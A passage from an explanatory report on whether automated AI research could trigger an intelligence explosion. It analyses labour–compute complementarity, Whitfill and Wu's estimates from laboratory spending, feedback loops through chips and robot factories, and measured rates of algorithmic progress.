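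To find the limit, hold K at 1 and give both inputs equal weight, so that α = 0.5:

Y = [0.5·L^ρ + 0.5]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y approaches a limit of 0.5^(1/ρ). This limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, when ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, when ρ = −0.4. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could not make progress faster than this limit.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Pace with 100,000× labour | Ceiling |
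|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | none |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with a 900-fold increase in research labour. Even with a fixed stock of chips and ρ = −0.4, that increase would immediately make software progress nearly five times faster.

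Further acceleration is much harder. Using Y as the research effort in the research equation gives

dA/dt = δ · Y^λ · A^(1−β)

Suppose each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency lets the laboratory run 1% more AI researchers. If 1% more labour raises Y by s%, progress keeps accelerating only while s·r is greater than 1. With equal weights and K = 1, s = L^ρ/(L^ρ + 1), which starts at 0.5 and, if ρ is negative, falls as labour grows.

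| ρ | s after a 900-fold increase in labour | r needed for further acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | above 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.20 | above 4.9 |
| −0.4 | 0.06 | above 16 |

Most of the central estimates of r in the previous section lie between 0.8 and 1.9. Davidson and Houlden include a discount for fixed compute in their r, so their threshold stays at 1. Under these assumptions, even mild complementarity would stop self-sustaining acceleration soon after AI took over the research, despite a tenfold jump in the pace of progress. Acceleration would continue only if better software made each AI researcher far more capable or reduced the compute that experiments need.

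### Does a number from manufacturing apply?

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked for estimates from other parts of the economy. It cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, usually rounded to −0.4. Epoch argued that complementarity this strong would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

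Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the two forecasts discussed earlier, replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He could not reconstruct Epoch's tenfold figure, but he agreed that ρ = −0.4 would cap the pace at about six times today's. Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which he took to imply ceilings of between 2 and 100 times today's pace. He mainly objected that these estimates are weak evidence about AI research.

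The studies behind them typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two. A software intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and economists have never tested the formula over such a range. The studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, whereas AIs doing research could become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if everyone in the workforce were as good as its best member instead of its median one.

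Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. One explanation, from Charles Jones, is that a business with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first, but later finds methods that suit its new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, while an industry would take years. But they would still have to test the new methods, which might take a lot of compute.

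Davidson also lists ways for a laboratory with abundant labour to get more from each chip. Researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing machine factory has no real equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Some evidence suggests that scarcity encourages such efforts. Epoch AI notes that having few chips pushes smaller laboratories to be efficient, and credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with important algorithmic innovations. It adds that rivals with more chips can more easily test whether an algorithm works at scale.

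Some improvements, such as better scaffolding or training data that the models generate themselves, might need few compute-heavy experiments. Forethought argues that a compute bottleneck would stop the intelligence explosion only if it blocked all of these routes, since only one has to work.

Davidson prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0, largely based on how fast he thinks progress could be with unlimited labour. He finds a maximum speed below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below thirty times somewhat implausible, so he rejects most of the economic estimates of ρ. He drew on conversations with AI researchers for these judgements, but no one has measured the maximum speed. Because he infers ρ from his view of that speed, his value of ρ is not independent evidence that such speeds are possible.

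He concludes that compute bottlenecks are unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages, because the pace of progress is similar across his range of ρ until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the difference is already substantial with a thousand times today's labour, when progress would be 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times faster at ρ = 0. The required values of r show that whether progress could accelerate further depends even more on ρ.

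The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Software progress has recently been about threefold a year. If it ran ten times faster, a year would bring ten threefold gains, or about 59,000-fold in total. Erdil gives a 10% chance of progress at roughly that pace, though it would have to last only a few months.

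### The argument from history

The formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, so if extra labour hits a ceiling, extra compute must too. According to one rough estimate, the compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the number of people working at the frontier by only three or four. If ρ were −0.4 and labour and compute had started in balance, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago. Laboratories should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper. Instead they have spent enormous sums on chips and still say they need more.

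Davidson accepts this as evidence against a strongly negative ρ when K stands for raw compute. It is much weaker evidence if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. If a laboratory's total compute and the size of its training runs both grow a hundredfold, the added chips don't let it run any more of these experiments.

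Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it does not appear to have. More researchers could have partly offset the drop in experiments, but strong complementarity between researchers and compute would have limited how much.

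A related thought experiment suggests that a fixed stock of chips doesn't put a low ceiling on the pace of progress. If OpenAI kept its chips but replaced its staff with researchers who think a tenth as fast and are no better than its median employee, progress would presumably slow down a lot. It would then be a strange coincidence if making the current staff faster and better brought almost no benefit. Sceptics can reply that researchers already ask for more compute, whereas the slow ones would struggle to use what they had. That is evidence that compute is scarce today, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is.

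### What four laboratories' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024).

They infer σ from how companies respond to prices. If a company keeps the cost of its research as low as possible, the formula implies

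ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/c) + constant

where w is the wage and c is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it uses only 41% more, σ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ as the slope of this relationship, after allowing for permanent differences between the companies.

With raw compute as the input, the estimate is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data raises the standard error to 0.66. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and the formula has no ceiling.

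They then replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, defined as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when uncertainty in the data is included. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

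The answer changes because experiments became more expensive relative to wages while compute became cheaper. Over the decade, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But a near-frontier experiment costs the price of compute multiplied by the size of the experiment, and training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper. Each experiment therefore became more expensive relative to a researcher, and companies kept paying for experiments instead of replacing them with people, which looks like complementarity.

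Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
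| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row is a check against confusing cause and effect. If researchers became more productive for some other reason, their wages and their use of compute might rise together, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the variation in pay that local wages for skilled workers could explain. The results barely changed, although local wages predicted prices less reliably in the near-frontier version.

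They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but in the fifth row, which calculates compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1. Taken literally, this would put the ceiling at around 300 times today's pace. The estimate is not precise enough to rule out a σ of 1, but it shows that the finding of strong substitution depends on how one measures the price of compute.

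### Weak points in the data

Whitfill and Wu had no direct measure of research compute for most companies and years. A press report put OpenAI's ratio of spending on research compute to spending on training compute at 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, which therefore cannot show a company cutting back on experiments when they become expensive. They acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

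The other inputs are also uncertain. The headcounts include product and operations staff. Wages for DeepMind until 2023 and for OpenAI's early years come from financial statements. The rest come mostly from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used in a given year.

A commenter on an early version posted online pointed out that the method implied OpenAI's research compute cost about $30 million, whereas the company had reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill replied that an error of this kind would not bias σ as long as it was unrelated to changes in prices. Another commenter objected that the data contain nothing about faster or more capable researchers, because companies could not buy much extra speed or capability, though AI might provide both.

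Whitfill and Wu do not say which model is correct. The raw-compute model has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. In the early version of their paper, they leaned towards the near-frontier experiments model and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, but the data were so patchy that they did not change their views much. The range of values for σ, from about 0 to 2.6, covers nearly the whole range of opinion in this debate.

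### Where research compute goes

Companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than the final training runs that produce their released models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI based the spending totals on press reports and did not count preparatory trial runs in the cost of final runs.

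In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extended the comparison to two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the companies' published models.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
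| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese figures cover a year that ends in 2025. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model. Leaving out that model's final training run lowers the share to about 12%. The table also compares spending, not calculations performed, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Even so, final runs took a small share at three very different companies.

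These findings cast doubt on the 1-to-3 ratio behind Whitfill and Wu's estimates. Under that ratio, research and other development work would cost a third as much as the final runs, but figures from Denain and Wu (the same Wu) imply that it cost OpenAI about nine times as much in 2024. Epoch AI notes that the press reports behind the ratio gave separate figures for training and research compute without clearly explaining the distinction. As with the earlier objection, a ratio that is wrong by a constant factor would leave σ unchanged, but one that shifted over time could bias it.

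Laboratories spend heavily on experiments because they value them, but σ cannot be inferred from that spending. In a competitive market, labour's share of research spending should equal s, the percentage by which 1% more labour would currently speed up progress. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. If research compute cost $1 billion, labour's share was 41%, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would accelerate only if r exceeded 2.4, even with ρ = 0. If research compute cost $4.5 billion, the share was 13% and r would have to exceed 7.

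Those thresholds are well above most estimates of r, which counts against a software intelligence explosion. But spending shares measure the value of labour only if laboratories can hire as many good researchers as they want at the going wage. Top researchers are scarce, and a company that cannot hire more of them may buy chips instead. One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling its researchers would help Anthropic considerably more than doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips.

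### How cheaper experiments could remove the bottleneck

The ceiling exists because labour grows while experimental compute stays at K = 1. But an algorithmic improvement that lets a chip run twice as many AI researchers might also let it run twice as many experiments. K would then grow too, even with the same number of chips.

Doubling labour and experiments together doubles research effort, Y, whatever the value of ρ. If efficiency, A, multiplies both inputs, Y therefore rises in proportion to A. The research equation then reduces to the simple model of automated research from the first section, with its threshold at r = 1. Complementarity changes the pace by a constant factor but no longer stops the acceleration.

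Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and the compute needed per experiment does not fall, acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find as A grows. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

In the intermediate case, the compute needed for a useful experiment falls, but more slowly than the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Suppose the number of experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run rises in proportion to A^η, where η is between 0 and 1. If labour and experiments are complements, the slower-growing input eventually determines the rate of progress, which keeps accelerating only if η·r is greater than 1. With r at 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' example, η has to exceed 0.72. Each doubling of efficiency would then have to reduce the compute needed for a useful experiment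 by at least 39%. For comparison, it would reduce the compute needed to run an AI researcher by 50%.

Whether the compute needed per experiment falls at this rate depends on what the lab needs to learn. If it wants to test a change on a model of fixed ability, a better algorithm directly reduces the compute required. If every test has to resemble the largest training run, the compute required doesn't fall, because the lab also uses the better algorithm to train a more capable model with all its training compute, and its experiments have to grow to match.

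A laboratory could avoid this for a while by keeping its best model at the same level of ability and using each algorithmic gain to train and run models of that level with less compute. It could then run more AI researchers and more experiments, and later put the accumulated gains into one much more capable model. This would work only if methods tested on models that need little compute still helped with one that needs far more. The elasticity of substitution describes how labour and experiments combine at one moment, and does not measure how quickly the compute needed for each experiment falls.

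### Experiments that could settle the question

Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate σ with randomised trials. In one possible design, teams of researchers with similar ability would work on the same problem with randomly assigned compute budgets, and the organisers would measure how much each team improved an algorithm. Randomisation would remove the main weakness of the company data, which is that wages, chip prices and the size of training runs all changed together.

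The formula suggests that the teams may need to differ in labour by much more than a factor of ten. With ten times as much labour and the same compute, progress would be 2.4 times faster at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 times faster at ρ = 0, and a noisy trial could easily miss that difference. With a thousand times as much labour, progress would be 4.9 times faster at ρ = −0.4 and 32 times faster at ρ = 0. No laboratory can hire a thousand times as many people, but it could give some teams a thousand times as many AI agents, provided the agents can do most of the work.

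Reducing a team's compute may be an easier experiment. If the team keeps its staff but gets a hundredth of the compute, its progress should fall to a tenth of its original pace at ρ = 0, and to about a twenty-fifth at ρ = −0.4. But a short trial could make compute look more essential than it is, because people who are used to plentiful chips need time to learn to work with fewer.

Separate experiments would have to measure how quickly the compute needed to test an idea falls. Researchers could look for improvements using very small models, then check which ones still helped in training runs ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger. If small runs reliably predicted the results of large ones, laboratories could keep making progress with smaller tests. Only a few companies have enough chips to run the final check at frontier scale, and they would have to divert those chips from their current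 research.

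## The case that AI would add its own chips, factories and power

The ceilings in the previous section are based on a fixed stock of chips. Capable AI could change that stock by designing better chips, running the factories that make them and earning the money to pay for both. Research could then speed up even where extra AI researchers add nothing, because each new chip allows more experiments. On this view, a shortage of compute would delay an acceleration, perhaps by years, but not prevent it.

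Better chips already power better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues point out. This feedback did not make the chip industry accelerate by itself, because keeping up with Moore's law took ever more researchers. Those who expect AI to expand its own hardware think this would change once AI could also do the work of the researchers, and later that of the factory workers.

### Three loops with different delays

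*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

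They expect AI to take over software work first, because AI companies can use their own work as training data. Chip research would come next, since it relies on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that researchers pass on in person. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

The delays get longer in the same order. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but making as many chips as already exist takes much longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it takes about a year, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has been doubling about every 12 months. Building a new chip factory takes years.

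The loops would add to one another, which gives three kinds of explosion:

| Explosion | Loops involved | Longest delay | Probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a model (months) | about 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Printing new chips (many months) | about 75% |
| Full-stack | All three | Building chip factories (years) | about 90% |

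These probabilities are very rough, and they ignore human obstacles such as regulation and war. The estimate for chip technology relies on historical data in which each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. That would be an r of about 5, far above most estimates for software. The value for AI would be lower, because the historical research inputs included more than thinking and chips are now closer to their physical limits.

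The case for the chip production loop depends less on evidence of this kind. If robots can build everything that production requires, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more, which puts the loop exactly at the threshold. Any improvement in the robots' design would push it above the threshold, unless the growing difficulty of extracting raw materials outpaced improvements in technology.

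Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens hardware delays so much that progress never noticeably slows. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until AI makes better chips and more of them. In the gradual one, it takes all three loops together to sustain an acceleration, which begins at about the pace of 2020–2024. The evidence for a compute bottleneck counts mainly against the rapid scenario. In the bumpy scenario, the bottleneck would cause a plateau that lasted until enough new hardware arrived.

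### Loops that are too weak alone

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can sustain one together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for this in a model of an innovation network, where research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive.

The table uses an invented example with only software and hardware. It shows how a 1% improvement in each affects the speed of progress in both.

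| | Speed of software progress | Speed of hardware progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | +0.5% | +0.6% |
| 1% better hardware | +0.4% | +0.6% |

Software has a growth exponent p of 0.5 when hardware is fixed, and hardware has an exponent of 0.6 when software is fixed. Each one's growth rate therefore falls as it improves.

When both can improve, growth in this example settles into a pattern in which hardware grows 1.375 times as fast as software. While software improves by 1%, hardware therefore improves by 1.375%, and the speed of progress changes as follows:

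software: 0.5 × 1% + 0.4 × 1.375% = 1.05%

hardware: 0.6 × 1% + 0.6 × 1.375% = 1.425%

In each case, the speed of progress rises by slightly more than the technology itself, so both growth rates increase. This would not happen with either technology alone.

For any number of sectors, the test is to put the effects into a matrix and find its dominant eigenvalue, the largest factor by which the matrix can scale up a mix of inputs without changing their proportions. Growth accelerates if this number is above 1. Here it is the larger solution of

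(0.5 − x)(0.6 − x) = 0.4 × 0.6

which is about 1.04.

Growth accelerates only weakly because the eigenvalue is so close to 1. Each doubling of software raises both growth rates by only 3.5%, so software would have to double about 66 times before it progressed ten times as fast. If it doubled once a year at the start, this would take 26 years, and software would have improved by a factor of about 10^20, well beyond the limits that Davidson and Houlden estimate for it. Weakening either cross effect by more than a sixth would end the acceleration.

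In a simple simulation that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. As with Solomonoff's equations, the singularity mostly shows where the model stops being realistic, but the result suggests that a little automation outside software could matter a great deal. It holds even with bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, though that is much of what sceptics doubt.

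### Revenue that buys compute

AI can also add to its hardware by earning money, even if it designs no chips and operates no robots. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same model to a whole economy, where the money comes from GDP, and to a single company. They consider it self-evident that the company version is already happening, since a growing AI firm can afford more chips and data.

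They show that acceleration requires three contributions to add up to more than 1. The first is the software loop, which contributes r in the simple fully automated case. The second comes from spending revenue on training compute and data, which raises capability directly. The third comes from spending revenue on compute for experiments and AI researchers, which speeds up algorithmic progress.

Suppose the software loop contributes 0.7, which is less than the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. If a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.4%, then spending revenue on training compute adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If research compute adds another 0.15, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates. Revenue could sustain an acceleration even without algorithmic progress, but only if the path through training compute and data contributed more than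 1.

Nobody has good values for most of these numbers. Including the economic loops means estimating five more elasticities, and Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their main calibration, partly because they expect the larger loops to be slower. Their model also assumes that compute grows in proportion to the money spent on it. One company can outbid its rivals for chips, but the industry can buy only what factories produce. If production cannot keep up, extra revenue raises chip prices instead of the number of chips.

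### Robots that build factories

Building and staffing more factories today takes more people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets out the theoretical argument that growth would become explosive without this limit. In standard models of growth through research, doubling both labour and machines doubles output even without new ideas, and new ideas raise it further. Unlike the human workforce, the supply of AI workers and robots would grow when an economy reinvested its output. The argument is somewhat credible because these models also explain past growth relatively well, though good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to obtain.

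Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, estimates how fast such growth might be. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, for example by giving real-time advice through phones, or through cameras and earpieces. This might raise physical output about tenfold by doubling workers' productivity, tripling firms' productivity, and moving enough people into manual work to double the manual workforce. After that, robots would have to replace people for growth to continue.

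They estimate in two ways how long a robot workforce would take to double for the first time, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to control the machines. One estimate starts from US manufacturing, which produces about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of physical capital it uses. If all of that value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

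The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, working day and night. It would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price covers only its share of an existing factory, and repeatedly doubling the number of robots would soon require new factories, built quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots. Their appendix ends with a looser range of "a few years, rather than months or decades". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

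Manufacturing also gets cheaper with experience. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the robots' growth rate to double for every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If we take the middle value of three, and the first doubling takes 12 months, each doubling would take about 79% as long as the one before. This is almost the same as the accelerating case in the first section's table, where ten doublings took 54 months.

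### An estimate from industrial accounts

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time from more detailed data. The US government's input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each one uses. Binder applies John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy described by such tables could grow. Assuming that robots or computers replace every worker and that production methods stay as they were in 2017, Binder finds that output could double roughly every year.

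An automated economy would grow faster than today's mostly because it would reinvest more. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, because additional factories would have no workers. An automated economy could put nearly all its output into expansion. Even if it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a longer technical account of the same approach, shows how much the doubling time depends on the assumptions. Output doubles in about 15 months if factories keep their current operating hours and in under 11 if they run around the clock. If robots and the compute to replace workers cost ten times as much as expected, doubling takes just over two years at current operating hours. The compute requirement is based on an estimate of the compute needed to match a human brain, and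 the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase in cost tests only part of the uncertainty.

These rates apply to an economy that already consists largely of heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from the present US economy, which produces far more services and consumer goods than rapid growth would require. It uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, to measure the economy's size. With consumption held at today's level and factories running as they do now, utility output takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. In a simpler version of the model, a smaller initial investment delays growth without changing its eventual rate. Output doubles in about 12 years if investors initially devote 0.1% of GDP to automated industry, compared with about five years if they devote 13%.

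### Construction, energy and the last human tasks

The estimates in *Part 2* assume that new capital is productive immediately. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. If machines worked around the clock, a realistic average delay would be about four to six months, which lengthens the first doubling of utilities from 2.4 years to about 4. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* finds that using a separate delay for each sector makes little difference. It also points out that production without people would need fewer offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems, which would speed up growth.

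Chip factories are a harder case than other factories. In a discussion of *Part 1*, one commenter argued that producing cutting-edge chips could be the main bottleneck because the industry is extremely complex and has long lead times. The reply was that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could expand their production early, though the model might miss a chip bottleneck because it groups chips into a larger sector. That possible omission matters more for AI self-improvement than for overall growth, since an economy with twice as much steel but the same number of advanced chips would have no more compute for experiments.

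Raw materials seem less of an obstacle. Mining is only about 1% of US output, and *Part 1* estimates that poorer metal ores would lengthen the doubling time by only about a week. Energy would have a larger effect. Building the capital for an economy four times the present size would largely use up the world's oil, and burning coal instead would do catastrophic damage to the climate. Binder expects an economy running on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs to have a doubling time closer to two years than one. Power supply is also slow to expand because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital.

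Some tasks may resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. If production doubled every year, it would reach that limit in a little over four years. Growth would then depend on automating the remaining tasks, which Binder thinks AI would probably have done by then. The argument holds only if displaced workers can do the remaining work.

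Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, are more cautious because they think such weak links would restrain explosive growth. In their very preliminary analysis of the US economy, most of the gains from automation have come from replacing people, who improve slowly, with machines that improve quickly. Any essential task that only people can do would then hold back the rest, as experiments do in the argument about a fixed stock of chips. Hardware growth could postpone that limit for several doublings, but only further automation would remove it.

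### How slow a loop can be

Self-sustaining acceleration can be slow, and Ord says that even feedback loops that take decades could contribute to self-improvement. A loop that waits years for each new chip factory still qualifies if the growth rate of AI progress keeps rising and AI's own work or earnings supply the added chips. Chips that people would have paid for anyway do not count, because they are an outside input.

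Very fast growth can also fail to meet the definition. Binder's automated economy doubles every year, compared with every few decades for physical output today, but with fixed technology its growth rate jumps once and then stays constant. The invented example of software and hardware meets the definition, but it accelerates so slowly that the change would be hard to recognise. For many years, most new chips would come from investment that people might have made anyway.

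## Whether algorithms keep improving when training compute does not grow

Until more chips arrive, AI progress has to come from software. The historical estimates of r suggest that software could keep improving quickly, but they cover years when the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold annually. If some algorithms only help in larger models, then part of the progress these estimates attribute to researchers came from growing compute. That part would end when training compute stopped growing, even if researchers had all the experimental compute they wanted.

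### Measuring what compute does not explain

No one can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers treat it as the gain in capability that growth in compute does not explain, much as economists credit technology with the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Cunningham and colleagues write the usual model as

C = A · T

where C is capability and T is training compute, so A is C/T. Anything other than compute that makes models better, such as better training data, ends up in A.

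One way to estimate A is to choose a level of capability and track how much compute models need to reach it. Few models are suitable for this, and a single pair can give an absurd result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

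The alternative is to fit a formula that relates compute, date and performance across many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, did this for hundreds of language models. It found that the compute needed for a given prediction error fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But Ho and his ​colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill later argued that such assumptions could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

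Ho collected the main estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. They include two more statistical estimates from 2025, one by Ho and colleagues and one by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. In 2025, Aaron Scher also tracked the compute needed to reach fixed levels of capability.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error after the main training run | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
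| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly the main training run | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly the main training run | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on method | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with an existing level of capability | 16× (median), 20× (best guess) | 2× to 200× |
| Ho, 2026 | Personal best guess for all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Matching an existing model can be much easier than building a better one. A laboratory can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, and reach nearly the same ability with much less compute. But this doesn't show that a laboratory could train a better model than any that exists without using more compute.

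Most of the figures also leave out much of the progress in training after the main run, because companies publish little about how much compute that training uses. One estimate of the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, is about tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks, though those models also cost more to run.

The compute needed to run AI researchers may fall at a different rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that the compute needed to run a model with a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Pooling this estimate with three based on training gives about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli finds that this rate is the largest source of uncertainty about whether software could drive an intelligence explosion.

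### Gains that appear only in large models

If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho found this hard to explain by algorithms alone, since the two models do not look that different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by experiment which innovations had produced the measured gains.

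Researchers started with a small version of a modern Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. They tested activation functions, the encoding of word positions, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and the optimiser that adjusts the network during training. Most of the newer versions cut the compute needed by less than half.

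They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, made small models 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three changes they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The combined gain was about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000×.

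To see whether larger models could fill that gap, they trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. They subtracted the part of the prediction error that no model could remove, and fitted the rest to a power of training compute:

| Model | Remaining error falls in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | T^(−0.093) |
| Transformer with older components | T^(−0.089) |
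| LSTM | T^(−0.067) |

The exponents of the two Transformers are almost equal, so the newer components save roughly the same fraction of compute at any size. The LSTM improves more slowly as compute grows. To match a modern Transformer trained with compute T, it needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows in proportion to T^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a remaining error of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5.

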